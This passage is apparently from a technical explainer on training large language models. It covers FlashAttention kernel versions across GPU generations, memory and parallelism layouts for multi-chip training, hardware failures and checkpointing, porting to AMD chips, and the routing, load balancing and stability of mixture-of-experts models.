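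Approximate attention methods reduced running time much less than they reduced FLOP. Dao and colleagues compared several methods on Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with inputs of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. The whole model ran 1.3 times as fast with Reformer as with standard attention, 1.8 times with Performer, 2.3 times with linear attention and 2.5 times with Linformer. It ran 2.4 times as fast with FlashAttention, which computes attention exactly. Running time fell less than FLOP partly because approximate attention doesn't speed up a model's other layers. Dao and colleagues attribute much of the rest of the difference to memory traffic, which researchers tended to ignore when they counted FLOP.

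Accuracy also varied. Linformer averaged 54.9%, compared with 59.3% for standard attention, but linear attention scored 59.6%. FlashAttention's developers ran these benchmarks, and they note that scores on this test depend heavily on tuning.

Approximate attention is faster on long enough texts because its running time grows roughly in proportion to their length, while the time for exact attention grows with the square of the length. In the same benchmarks, approximate methods began to overtake FlashAttention somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Even so, Dao (2023) wrote in *FlashAttention-2* that, as far as he knew, most large training runs still used standard attention. A fast exact kernel let developers use longer texts without risking an expensive run on an approximation. The two approaches can also be combined. A version of FlashAttention that skips most of the tiles ran two to four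 times as fast as the full version.

### A new bottleneck on each chip

The original FlashAttention still left most of the A100's arithmetic capacity idle, and each newer chip has required a substantial redesign of the kernel. The shares of peak throughput below are for 16-bit attention.

| Version | Chip | Share of peak | Main obstacle it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 25–40% | Traffic to HBM |
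| 2 (2023) | A100 | 50–73% | Idle processing units and slow non-matrix arithmetic |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | up to 75% | Matrix units waiting for softmax |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | up to 71% | Exponentials and on-chip memory traffic |

Version 1 gave each head of each text to one processing unit. Long texts usually mean small batches, and two texts with 16 heads each would occupy only 32 of the A100's 108 units. Version 2 also divides each text among units, an idea Dao credits to Phil Tillet, who had used it in the Triton programming language. It also waits until the end to divide by the softmax denominator, because an A100 does ordinary arithmetic 16 times more slowly than matrix arithmetic. Hazy Research (2023), the Stanford group behind the kernel, said it had completely rewritten the code.

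When Dao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on texts of 8,192 tokens, each A100 ran at 72 trillion FLOP per second without FlashAttention, 170 trillion with version 1 and 220 trillion with version 2. These rates overstate utilization because they count the whole attention table, when a language model uses only half of it, but the comparison between versions still holds.

The H100's peak rate is 3.2 times the A100's, but moving version 2 to the H100 raised the kernel's top speed only from 230 to 335 trillion FLOP per second. One reason was that the H100 can compute only 3.9 trillion exponentials per second. With heads of size 128, the exponentials in softmax take about half as long as the matrix multiplications, and version 2 did not overlap the two effectively. Shah and colleagues had two groups of threads alternate, with one computing softmax while the other used the matrix units. This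 raised the speed in one test from 570 to 620–640 trillion FLOP per second. With further overlapping, version 3 reached 740 trillion.

NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, doubled the matrix multiplication rate again but left the number of exponentials per clock cycle in each processing unit unchanged. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach et al., 2026) calculates that a typical tile needs 1,024 cycles each for matrix multiplication and exponentials. The paper's kernel instead computes 10–25% of the exponentials on the chip's general-purpose units, using a polynomial. The polynomial's error is at most 0.009%, while rounding the result to BF16 can introduce an error of 0.39%.

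Version 4 also skips most of the rescaling in the running softmax. The number subtracted from the scores doesn't have to be the exact maximum, as long as the denominator and output use the same number and nothing overflows. The kernel therefore rescales only when a new maximum would change earlier results by a factor of more than 256. In the example above, the maximum rises from 3 to 5, which would change earlier results by a factor of only 7.4, so the kernel would keep subtracting 3 and end with 328.0 / 8.892, which is again 36.9.

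In the backward pass, traffic to on-chip memory was the bottleneck, taking about 30% longer than the matrix multiplications. Pairs of processing units now share some of the data they load, which in theory reduces the gap to 5%. Zadouri and colleagues found that the forward pass ran 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as the first version they tested of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library. NVIDIA has since built many of the same techniques into cuDNN, which now runs at a similar speed.

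NVIDIA then doubled the rate at which the B300 computes exponentials, which should relieve the bottleneck that version 4 worked around. Kernel developers have also moved to shorter number formats. *FLAMIA* (2026) introduces 4-bit and 8-bit attention kernels for training, and *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) identifies managing a small on-chip memory for matrix results as the main limit on overlapping work. *MpFA* (2026) points out that even within the Blackwell generation, kernels written for one design cannot fully exploit another, because the two designs deliver data to their matrix units differently.

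### Longer contexts

The clearest benefit of these kernels is that models can train on longer texts in a reasonable time. With FlashAttention, Dao and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on texts of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days. Training with Megatron-LM took 4.7 days on texts a quarter as long, and the resulting model predicted text less well, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.2 against 17.5. Longer inputs also helped on some practical tasks. When models classified European Court of Human Rights cases, the score rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384.

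Standard attention is impractical at the 131,072 tokens that Meta used in the last stage of Llama 3's pre-training, because a single table for one head would take 34 billion bytes. Rabe and Staats's method would have solved the memory problem without FlashAttention, but training would have been much slower.

The training speedups that faster attention gives small models do not carry over directly to large ones. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, comparing tokens in a text of 8,192 tokens adds about a third to the arithmetic of a model with a width of 2,048, which is typical for 1.3 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B it adds only 4%, so faster attention shortens the whole training run much less unless the texts are longer.

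For a fixed number of training tokens, the arithmetic in attention grows in proportion to text length, and no version of FlashAttention changes that. A kernel that runs twice as fast can therefore process texts twice as long in the same time, as Dao observed of version 2. Current chips leave little room for further speedups of this kind. Well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90% of peak speed, so a kernel already at 71% could become at most about 1.3 times as fast in the same number format. Larger gains require number formats with fewer bits or a change to attention itself, such as compressing the keys and values.

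## Splitting a model across thousands of chips

Training a model takes about eight times as much memory as storing its weights in 16 bits. Developers usually train large language models with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. In mixed precision, each parameter then needs 16 bytes:

| What the chips store | Bytes per parameter |
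|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Master weight, FP32 | 4 |
| Average of gradients, FP32 | 4 |
| Average of squared gradients, FP32 | 4 |

Training a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters takes 2,800 GB of memory, not counting activations. That requires 35 chips with 80 GB each, or ten of AMD's MI350X chips, which have 288 GB each. Nobody could train the model on such chips without a way to split it across them.

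Engineers can split the batch of texts, the weight matrices, the sequence of layers or the individual texts. Each choice saves a different kind of memory and requires different communication between chips, so the largest runs combine several.

### Splitting the batch

In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different texts. After the backward pass, the chips average their gradients so that all copies make the same update. This speeds up training but saves no memory, because each of 64 chips would still store the same 2,800 GB.

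ZeRO, a method that Rajbhandari and colleagues published in 2020, removes the duplicates. Each chip permanently keeps only its own share of the optimizer state (the master weights and the two averages), and in the stronger versions only its share of the gradients and weights as well. For the 175-billion-parameter model on 64 chips, this gives:

| What the chips divide among themselves | Memory per chip |
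|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,800 GB |
| Optimizer state | 733 GB |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 388 GB |
| Optimizer state, gradients and weights | 44 GB |

Only the last version fits on an 80 GB chip. The chips then have to collect each layer's weights from one another just before using them, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes software that collects the weights while the chips are computing. For Llama 3, Meta divided the optimizer state and gradients but kept each layer's weights on the chips after the forward pass, which used more memory but avoided collecting them again.

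ZeRO can split a matrix anywhere because Adam updates each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, needs the whole gradient matrix at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's engineers therefore had to assign complete matrices to chips and balance the load when they adopted Muon. The scheme typically wastes less than 10% of memory on padding.

The number of texts in a batch also limits data parallelism. Llama 3 405B trained on batches of about 16.8 million tokens, or 2,048 texts of 8,192 tokens each. With one text per chip, 14,336 of Meta's 16,384 chips would have been idle. Developers can enlarge the batch, but beyond some point this makes training less effective per token. In small trials for K2-Horizon, halving the planned batch size improved validation loss at two of three model widths, and the team halved the batch for its largest model.

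### Splitting the layers

Tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices inside each layer. The best-known version comes from NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. The feed-forward part of a simple transformer layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a function f to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix B. Two chips can share this work if A is cut into left and right halves and B into top and bottom halves:

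f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each chip computes one term, and the chips communicate only to add the terms together. Attention can be split similarly because its heads work independently.

The drawback is that the chips must add up their results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice more in the backward pass. In Llama 3.1 405B, each result takes 268 MB for one text of 8,192 tokens. At the link speeds given earlier, eight chips in one server would need about 2 milliseconds per layer for the two forward-pass exchanges, compared with 6.6 milliseconds of arithmetic at peak speed. Eight chips in eight different servers would need about 19 milliseconds for the exchanges and would spend most of their time waiting. Meta and the K2-Horizon team both kept tensor parallelism within a server.

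Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a run of consecutive layers called a stage. A stage passes only its final activations to the next one, so slower links are good enough. But chips sit idle because the second stage can't start until the first has finished. GPipe, a Google system from 2019, reduces the wait by cutting each batch into micro-batches that follow one another through the stages.

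Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and each stage takes one unit of time per micro-batch. The last stage receives its first micro-batch after p − 1 units and then works for m units, so the whole batch takes m + p − 1. Every stage is busy for m of those units. The backward pass follows the same pattern in reverse, which gives:

idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 8 stages and 8 micro-batches, the chips are idle for 7/15 of the time, or 47%. With 64 micro-batches, the share falls to 7/71, or 10%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts typical idle time at 15–25% with four stages, which corresponds to 9–17 micro-batches by this formula.

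GPipe runs every micro-batch forward before starting the backward pass, so activations accumulate in memory. PipeDream, another early system, alternates forward and backward passes so each stage can discard activations sooner. The original PipeDream also let stages continue without waiting for the latest weight update. This removed most of the idle time but changed the mathematics of training, because some gradients were computed with outdated weights.

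Narayanan and colleagues (2021) cut idle time without that side effect by giving each chip several short stages from different parts of the model instead of one long stage. With V stages per chip, the formula becomes (p − 1) / (Vm + p − 1), where p now counts the chips in the pipeline. In the example with 8 micro-batches, four stages per chip would reduce idle time from 47% to 18% but would require four times as many transfers.

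Some developers avoid pipeline parallelism. The K2-Horizon team trained a 375-billion-parameter model with tensor parallelism inside each server and ZeRO across the rest of the cluster, because in its earlier work the idle time from pipelining had outweighed the memory savings.

### Activations and long texts

The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and storing them can take more memory than the weights. Activation checkpointing stores only some of them and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches them. Recomputing everything amounts to a second forward pass, which for a model with N parameters adds 2N operations per token to the usual 6N, or a third more arithmetic.

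*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and AMD, shows how much recomputing activations can slow training. A GPT-type model with 1.3 billion parameters ran at 96.4 examples per second on an MI350X, which could store all the activations. On NVIDIA's B200, which has 180 GB of memory, the model fitted only with heavy recomputation and ran at 71.5 examples per second. Developers therefore try to recompute only results that need little computation. DeepSeek's software lets its engineers mark individual intermediate results for recomputation, and Meta used no recomputation when training Llama 3 on 8,192-token texts.

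A text of 131,072 tokens produces 16 times as many activations as one of 8,192 tokens. Context parallelism splits the text among chips. Most of a transformer handles each token separately, but attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the chips have to exchange them. In Llama 3.1 405B, 128 query heads share 8 key and value heads, which keeps this traffic small.

A token near the end of a text attends to far more tokens than one near the beginning, so giving each chip one consecutive piece would divide the work unevenly. Meta instead cut each text into twice as many pieces as there were chips and paired them from opposite ends. With two chips, one took the first and last of the four pieces and the other took the middle two.

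DeepSeek needed a different scheme for V4, whose attention compresses the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry. A group of tokens can be split between two chips, so each chip first sends its last few uncompressed entries to the next chip.

### Combining the methods

Meta arranged the four methods for Llama 3 405B according to how much communication each requires. In the layout for 8,192-token texts on 16,384 chips:

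- the 8 chips of a server shared every layer through tensor parallelism;
- 16 of these groups formed a pipeline, so 128 chips held one copy of the model;
- 128 copies processed different texts.

Each chip then held about 3.2 billion parameters, or 6.3 GB of 16-bit weights, and ZeRO spread the gradients and optimizer state over the 128 copies. For 131,072-token texts, Meta used 16-way context parallelism and only 8 copies. Data parallelism can use the slowest links because chips can fetch weights and send gradients while they compute. Meta has since placed copies in different buildings, where the delay between chips is 30 times as long as within a rack.

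Choosing a layout is hard because a change that saves memory often adds communication. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) compared layouts for a 30-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 NVIDIA A100 chips. Seven layouts ran out of memory. Among the 24 that fit, utilization ranged from 47% to 62%, and the slowest took a third longer per step than the fastest. Meta built software to predict a layout's memory use and speed before trying it. The physical location of the chips also affects speed. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, assigning servers at random on a 512-chip cluster can make a job two to three times slower.

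### Why utilization does not simply rise

Better software might be expected to raise utilization year after year. The published figures show no such trend:

| Year | Model | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Llama, 30 billion parameters, best layout | 64 A100 | 62% |
| 2024 | Llama 3 405B, 8,192-token texts | 8,192 H100 | 43% |
| 2024 | Llama 3 405B, 8,192-token texts | 16,384 H100 | 41% |
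| 2024 | Llama 3 405B, 131,072-token texts | 16,384 H100 | 38% |
| 2026 | Beam, mixture of experts | 6,144 Blackwell | 18% |

These runs differ in almost everything that affects utilization. The 2023 test used a small model on eight servers' worth of chips, and data had little distance to travel. Llama 3 needed a 16-way pipeline and a network that linked thousands of servers.

Two of the Llama 3 rows isolate the effect of cluster size. Doubling the number of chips without enlarging the batch halved the number of texts per copy of the model, from 32 to 16. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the drop in utilization from 43% to 41% to this smaller batch per copy. If each micro-batch contained one text and each chip held eight one-layer stages, idle time in the pipeline would have risen from about 5.5% to 10.5%. The larger cluster still trained about 1.9 times as fast as the smaller one.

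The chips and the type of model also changed. Beam's chips have a much higher peak speed than Meta's H100s, so at 18% utilization each still did about 405 trillion useful operations per second, almost the same as the H100s' 400 trillion. Beam is also a mixture-of-experts model. Sending tokens to their experts can lower utilization, but such a model may still cost less to train because it needs less arithmetic per token. High utilization is still possible on recent chips, at least for smaller models. Hu's BF16 training of an 8-billion-parameter model works out at about 43%.

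### Failures become routine

In ordinary synchronous training, one failure stops every chip, and idle chips waste money just as inefficient kernels do. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. About 78% had confirmed or suspected hardware causes, including 148 faulty chips and 72 failures of the chips' high-bandwidth memory. Automated tools handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual work. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

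At 16,384 chips, this is one interruption per 50,700 chip-hours, or nearly six years per chip. If chips fail independently, the time between interruptions is 50,700 hours divided by their number:

| Chips | Expected time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 8 | 9 months |
| 1,000 | 2 days |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |

To limit the loss, training software regularly saves a copy of the model, also called a checkpoint, and restarts from the latest one. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If each save pauses the run for s seconds, failures come every T seconds on average, and the software saves every τ seconds, the share of time lost is roughly:

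s/τ + τ/(2T)

The run loses the least time when the interval between saves is τ = √(2sT), where s is the pause for each save and T is the average time between failures. With a hypothetical pause of 10 seconds and a failure every 3.1 hours, the best interval is about 8 minutes and the run loses 4% of its time. With a failure every 18 minutes, the run would lose 14% even at the best interval, not counting restart time. A larger cluster therefore needs faster saving as well as more reliable parts. For Llama 3, Meta built storage that could absorb 2 trillion bytes per second, with peaks of 7 trillion.

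*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and 95–97% effective training time at about 32,000 chips. Llama 3's rate was about 3.8, so Meta's hardware and fault handling had improved. At 100,000 chips, the paper gives a failure every 18 minutes, about three times as often as the per-server rate at 32,000 chips implies. It describes the 18-minute figure as an estimate in one place and as production data in another.

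Restarting also took longer on the larger cluster. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds at 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds at 98,000, and the first training step after a restart could take several minutes. A full recovery took up to 10 minutes. If 10 of every 18 minutes were lost, only 44% of the time would go into training.

Salpekar and colleagues avoided most of this by letting each copy of the model fail separately. The other copies continue while the broken one restarts and fetches current weights from them. In its first step after restarting, it contributes a gradient of zero, and all copies then have the same weights again. The method cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80%. Some steps use fewer texts than planned, which slightly changes the training calculation. Tests on 256 chips showed no significant effect on the final model,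 but accuracy at 100,000 chips is extrapolated from those tests.

A defective chip can return wrong numbers without stopping the run or producing an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during the training of Gemini. Numerical faults in seven servers caused 37 interruptions on Meta's 32,000-chip cluster, and finding each cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. To find faulty servers, Meta repeats identical calculations and looks for machines whose results differ.

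Slow chips are also hard to find, because every other chip slows down with them. Salpekar and colleagues look for the chip that spends the least time in communication, because the slow chip reaches each exchange last and never has to wait for the others.

### What it takes to change chips

Much of this software is most developed for NVIDIA's chips. Meta's work with AMD gives some idea of how much the accumulated engineering matters, because it compared two chips with similar specifications. AMD's MI350X peaks at 2,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and NVIDIA's B200 at 2,250 trillion, and both can read up to 8 trillion bytes per second from memory.

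AMD's tools translate most NVIDIA code automatically, but the translated code often ran slowly. NVIDIA's chips run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's use groups of 64. The MI350X also consists of eight smaller chips, so a counter that all eight update can become a bottleneck. AMD's communication library was at first half as fast as NVIDIA's, but the engineers brought it to within 10–15% of NVIDIA's speed. They also cut one attention kernel's forward pass from 1.47 to 0.59 milliseconds.

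For one model, the changes together raised throughput to 1.5 times that of the direct port. Using the MI350X's larger memory for bigger batches and less recomputation, along with placing the model's lookup tables better, accounts for a factor of 1.26. That leaves a factor of about 1.2 for kernels.

Across ten production models, the MI350X averaged 101.2% of the B200's throughput, ranging from 82% to 130%. Meta runs its B200s at 750 watts and its MI350Xs at 1,000, so the result may not hold in other data centres. All ten models are recommendation models, which Meta trained on 8 to 128 chips. Zhang and colleagues mention training language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs but give no results for it. In a separate test on a small transformer, automatically generated kernels were still 30% slower on the MI350X than on the B200.

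AI agents did some of the porting by repairing code that failed to compile and rewriting slow kernels. They succeeded on more than 80% of the dozens of kernels Meta gave them and cut development time about tenfold. This may make NVIDIA's software lead easier to match, though Meta's agents relied on tuning rules that its engineers had already worked out.

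## Making sparse mixture-of-experts models trainable

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token uses every weight, so engineers know in advance how much work each chip will have. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a router selects the weights for each token as the model runs, so each chip's workload can vary. Poor routing can overload some chips, leave others idle or ruin the training run.

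### One token's path through the layer

An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward part of a transformer layer with several networks of the same kind, the experts. Each token goes through four steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a small weight matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_i.
3. The k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the others do nothing.
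4. The layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

y = Σ p_i E_i(x)

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 1, only the first expert runs, and the output is 0.64 × E_1(x). Because the probability multiplies the expert's output, the router receives a gradient and learns along with the rest of the model.

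Adding experts adds parameters but almost no arithmetic, as long as each token still uses the same number of experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) tested this on pre-transformer language models. All the models did about 8 million multiplications and additions per word and used four experts at a time. The model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity than the one with four. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) found a similar benefit in transformers. A 64-expert model took one-seventh of the training time to reach the same quality as a dense model that did the same amount of arithmetic per token.

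Even so, Fedus and colleagues noted that few developers used sparse models. They blamed complexity, communication overhead, unstable training and the success of dense models, which left little reason to try alternatives. MoE's general adoption has no agreed date. Meta still chose a dense design for Llama 3 in 2024, seven years after the 2017 paper, but DeepSeek-V3, released that December, was an MoE model.

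### Router collapse

Without correction, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the experts selected most often learn faster and the router then selects them even more. The remaining experts take up memory without contributing much, and the other chips sit idle until those holding the popular experts finish.

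The 2017 paper added random noise to the scores and two extra terms to the loss. Fedus and colleagues used a single term:

balancing loss = α × N × Σ f_i P_i

N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert. With four experts, the part after α works out as follows:

| Routing | f_i and P_i | N Σ f_i P_i |
|---|---|---|
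| Balanced | 0.25 each | 4 × (4 × 0.0625) = 1 |
| Uneven | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08 |
| Collapsed | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 × 1 = 4 |

The shares f_i are counts and have no useful gradient, but the probabilities P_i vary smoothly. Training therefore lowers this loss by pushing down each P_i in proportion to that expert's share of the tokens. The weight α was 0.01, so the loss term would be 0.01 under perfect balance and only 0.04 under complete collapse.

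A balancing loss can worsen a model's predictions, since it pushes the router towards even loads when uneven ones might work better. DeepSeek mostly avoids this by balancing the experts outside the loss. It adds a separate bias to each expert's score when selecting experts, but leaves the bias out when weighting their outputs. After every step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a fixed amount and raises the bias of underused ones.

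In DeepSeek-V4, each adjustment is 0.001. Suppose an overloaded expert has a score of 0.500 for some token and an underused one has 0.490. After six steps the adjusted scores are 0.494 and 0.496, so the token goes to the second expert. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes a very small balancing loss, with a weight of 0.0001, which prevents extreme imbalance within a single text. In the model's first three MoE layers, a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts, with no learned routing.

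### Dropped tokens

Balancing makes the loads roughly equal, but early MoE software needed them to be exactly equal. Google's TPU chips required programs to fix the size of every matrix in advance, and the standard routine for multiplying many matrices at once accepted only matrices of the same size. Engineers therefore gave each expert a fixed capacity:

capacity = (tokens / experts) × capacity factor

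With 1,024 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 320 tokens. If the router sends 400 to one expert, 80 of them skip the layer and continue unchanged. If it sends 200 to another, the software fills the 120 empty places with zeros, and the chip spends time multiplying them.

In *MegaBlocks*, Gale, Narayanan and colleagues (2022) measured how much dropping tokens raises a model's loss. They trained small models with 64 experts per MoE layer on 10 billion tokens. The MoE model's validation loss was 0.15 lower than a dense model's with a capacity factor of 1, and 0.26 lower when no tokens were dropped. But making room for every token more than doubled the arithmetic in the MoE layers.

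MegaBlocks solved this with new kernels that treat the experts' work as one large matrix, empty except for one block per expert. The blocks can have different heights. Each block consists of 128-by-128 tiles, so the software only has to round an expert's load up to a multiple of 128, which wastes little when experts receive thousands of tokens each. The table shows how much faster MegaBlocks trained models to the same loss than Tutel, Microsoft's MoE library.

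| Tutel's method | 0.8 billion parameters | 3.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding enough padding to keep every token | 1.38× | 2.0× | 4.35× |
| Dropping tokens, with the best capacity factor | 1.38× | 1.37× | 1.18× |

Much of MegaBlocks' 4.35-fold speedup over Tutel came from saving memory. Padding took up so much memory in Tutel that it could process only one-eighth as many texts at a time. Training with MegaBlocks was also 1.8 to 2.4 times as fast as training dense models with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM.

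Other evidence suggests that dropped tokens matter less. In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) found that raising the capacity factor from 1 to 1.25 improved the loss by only 0.011, and that fine-tuned models did about as well when they dropped 10–15% of tokens. The damage probably depends on how evenly the router spreads tokens. MegaBlocks made the question less important. Like FlashAttention, it computes the intended layer exactly, so developers no longer had to choose between an approximation and a slow program.

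### Rounding errors in the router

MoE models are also more prone to diverge than dense ones. An earlier Google model had trained entirely in FP32 to avoid this, giving up the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. Fedus and colleagues found that only the router needed FP32. Their 32-expert model diverged when trained in BF16. With the router alone in FP32, it matched the quality of full FP32 training and processed 1,390 examples per second, the same as BF16, compared with 1,160 for full FP32. Each chip does its router calculations locally and converts the results to BF16 before sending them to other chips, so the extra precision adds no traffic.

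Routers are sensitive to small errors in their scores because the exponentials in softmax magnify them. Zoph and colleagues give the example of ten experts with a score of 128 and one with 128.5. The last expert should get a probability of 14.2%, but BF16 numbers just above 128 are a whole unit apart, so 128.5 rounds to 128 and the probability falls to 9.1%. Subtracting 128 from every score would leave the correct probabilities unchanged, and BF16 can represent the resulting 0 and 0.5 exactly. Large scores therefore increase rounding error without allowing the router to produce any probabilities that smaller scores could not.

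Fedus and colleagues also started training from smaller random weights, drawn with one-tenth of the usual variance. After 3,500 steps, the loss averaged 2.72 across three runs, compared with 3.60 for the usual starting weights, and it varied much less from run to run.

Even with the two fixes, Switch-XXL, which has 395 billion parameters, was sometimes unstable, and the team did not train it for the full planned length. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters showed no instability. Switch-XXL does about seven times as much arithmetic per text as the larger model, so the number of parameters alone does not determine the risk of instability.

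Zoph and colleagues found that even an FP32 router was unreliable at the largest scales. They added a term called the router z-loss, which penalizes large scores directly. For B tokens, where x_j is a token's score for expert j:

z-loss = (1/B) × Σ over tokens of (log Σ_j e^(x_j))²

In the example with scores around 128, the z-loss is about 17,000. With the paper's weight of 0.001, this adds 17 to the training loss, far more than the prediction loss. With scores of 0 and 0.5, it adds only 0.006. Cutting off large scores would not help, because they have already been rounded by then.

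The researchers compared the z-loss with other remedies on a 32-expert model that failed in about a third of runs. Smaller models rarely failed, and larger ones took too much compute to train repeatedly.

| Change | Stable runs | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 1.755 |
| Router z-loss | 3 of 3 | 1.741 |
| Noise in the router's input | 3 of 3 | 1.777 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) | 3 of 3 | 1.822 |
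| Removing the multiplication in the feed-forward layers | 3 of 3 | 1.849 |
| Removing the learned scales in normalization | 3 of 3 | 2.020 |
| Strict limits on the size of updates | 3 of 3 | 4.206 |

A change with no effect would have a 30% chance of passing all three runs, so the table is better evidence of each remedy's drawbacks than of whether it works. Later results do support the z-loss. Zoph and colleagues used it to train a model with 269 billion parameters, and *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open MoE model, found that the z-loss reduced loss spikes and improved quality while lowering throughput by about 2%.

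### Spikes in DeepSeek-V4

In late 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained the 671-billion-parameter V3 without any irrecoverable loss spikes or rollbacks. But *DeepSeek-V4*, which covers the next generation, Flash with 284 billion parameters and Pro with 1.6 trillion, acknowledges notable instability in training. The engineers could return to an earlier copy of the model after a loss spike, but this did not prevent further spikes.

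They found that the spikes consistently coincided with outliers in the MoE layers, and that routing seemed to make the outliers worse. They responded in two ways. The first, anticipatory routing, prevents a change in the weights from immediately changing the routing. At step t, the model processes each token with its current weights but sends it to the experts that the weights from several steps earlier would have chosen.

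To avoid keeping two sets of weights in memory, the software fetches the data for step t in advance, runs the older model on it once, and stores only the choice of experts. Anticipatory routing slows training by about 20% while it is active, so the software uses it only after a spike. It rolls training back a short way, trains with anticipatory routing for a while, and then returns to normal. The added time over the whole run was negligible.

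The second measure limits the outliers themselves. Each expert multiplies two intermediate values, called the linear and gate components. DeepSeek kept the linear component between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so their product can't be much larger than 100 in either direction. In the table above, removing a similar multiplication made Zoph and colleagues' model more stable but worse, which suggests why it could help to keep the multiplication and remove only the extreme values, as DeepSeek did.

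DeepSeek says neither measure harmed the models' performance, though it reports no comparison runs for either. It also says it does not fully understand why the measures work. Although V3 had trained smoothly, DeepSeek evidently still had to work out how to train a larger model with a different attention design and optimizer.

The choice of optimizer may also affect training stability. DeepSeek switched most of V4's weights to Muon partly because it found training more stable with it. But *EnergyCal* (Fujitake, October 2026) reports intermittent spikes in a 4-billion-parameter MoE model trained with Muon and a variant called MuonH. An expert that receives no tokens in a step can still change, because the optimizer carries over part of its earlier gradients. Fujitake's method reduces an expert's update when the update is weak or concentrated in a few directions. With plain Muon, it cut the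 average number of spikes per run from 11.7 to 3.0 or 1.7, depending on the setting, and slightly improved the final loss.

The runs were short, at 1.3 billion tokens each, and each setting had three. The method also shrank the experts' updates by 3–4% on average, and Fujitake did not test whether shrinking all the updates equally would have worked as well. Freezing the suspected weights for one step just before two of the spikes did not prevent either spike.

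### Moving tokens between chips

The experts of a large model do not fit on one chip, so engineers spread them across many, which is called expert parallelism. After the router assigns each token to its experts, every chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold those experts and later receives the results. This is an all-to-all exchange, because any chip may have tokens for any other.

The arrangement also solves what Shazeer and colleagues called the shrinking batch problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends each token to 6 of 384 experts, so the average expert receives only 1 token in 64. Giving each expert the 300 or so tokens that keep an H100 busy therefore takes a batch of around 19,000 tokens. Many chips can supply a batch that large by pooling the tokens from their separate texts.

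Whether the exchange slows training depends on how much arithmetic each transfer pays for. *DeepSeek-V4* works this out for one token and one expert. If h is the width of the model and d is the width of the expert, the expert has three weight matrices of h × d numbers, which at 2 FLOP per weight makes 6hd FLOP. The token travels to the expert as h 8-bit numbers and comes back as h 16-bit numbers, a total of 3h bytes. The chip can hide the transfer behind its arithmetic if its peak rate C and link bandwidth B satisfy:

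C / B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d = 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 FLOP per byte

The model's width cancels out, so the condition depends only on the width of the experts. V4-Flash, whose experts are 2,048 wide, needs links 1.5 times as fast for the same chip.

An H100 working in FP8 does about 4,400 FLOP in the time it takes to send one byte to another chip in its server. This satisfies the condition for V4-Pro, but without overlap the transfers would still take 42% of the combined time for expert computation and transfers. Over the 400-gigabit links between servers in Meta's Llama 3 cluster, the chip could do about 40,000 FLOP in the time it takes to send a byte. The transfers would then take more than six times as long as the arithmetic, so overlap could not hide them. This is why Reflection kept Beam's expert traffic inside each rack. It also explains why DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for the balance point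 instead of continually adding bandwidth.

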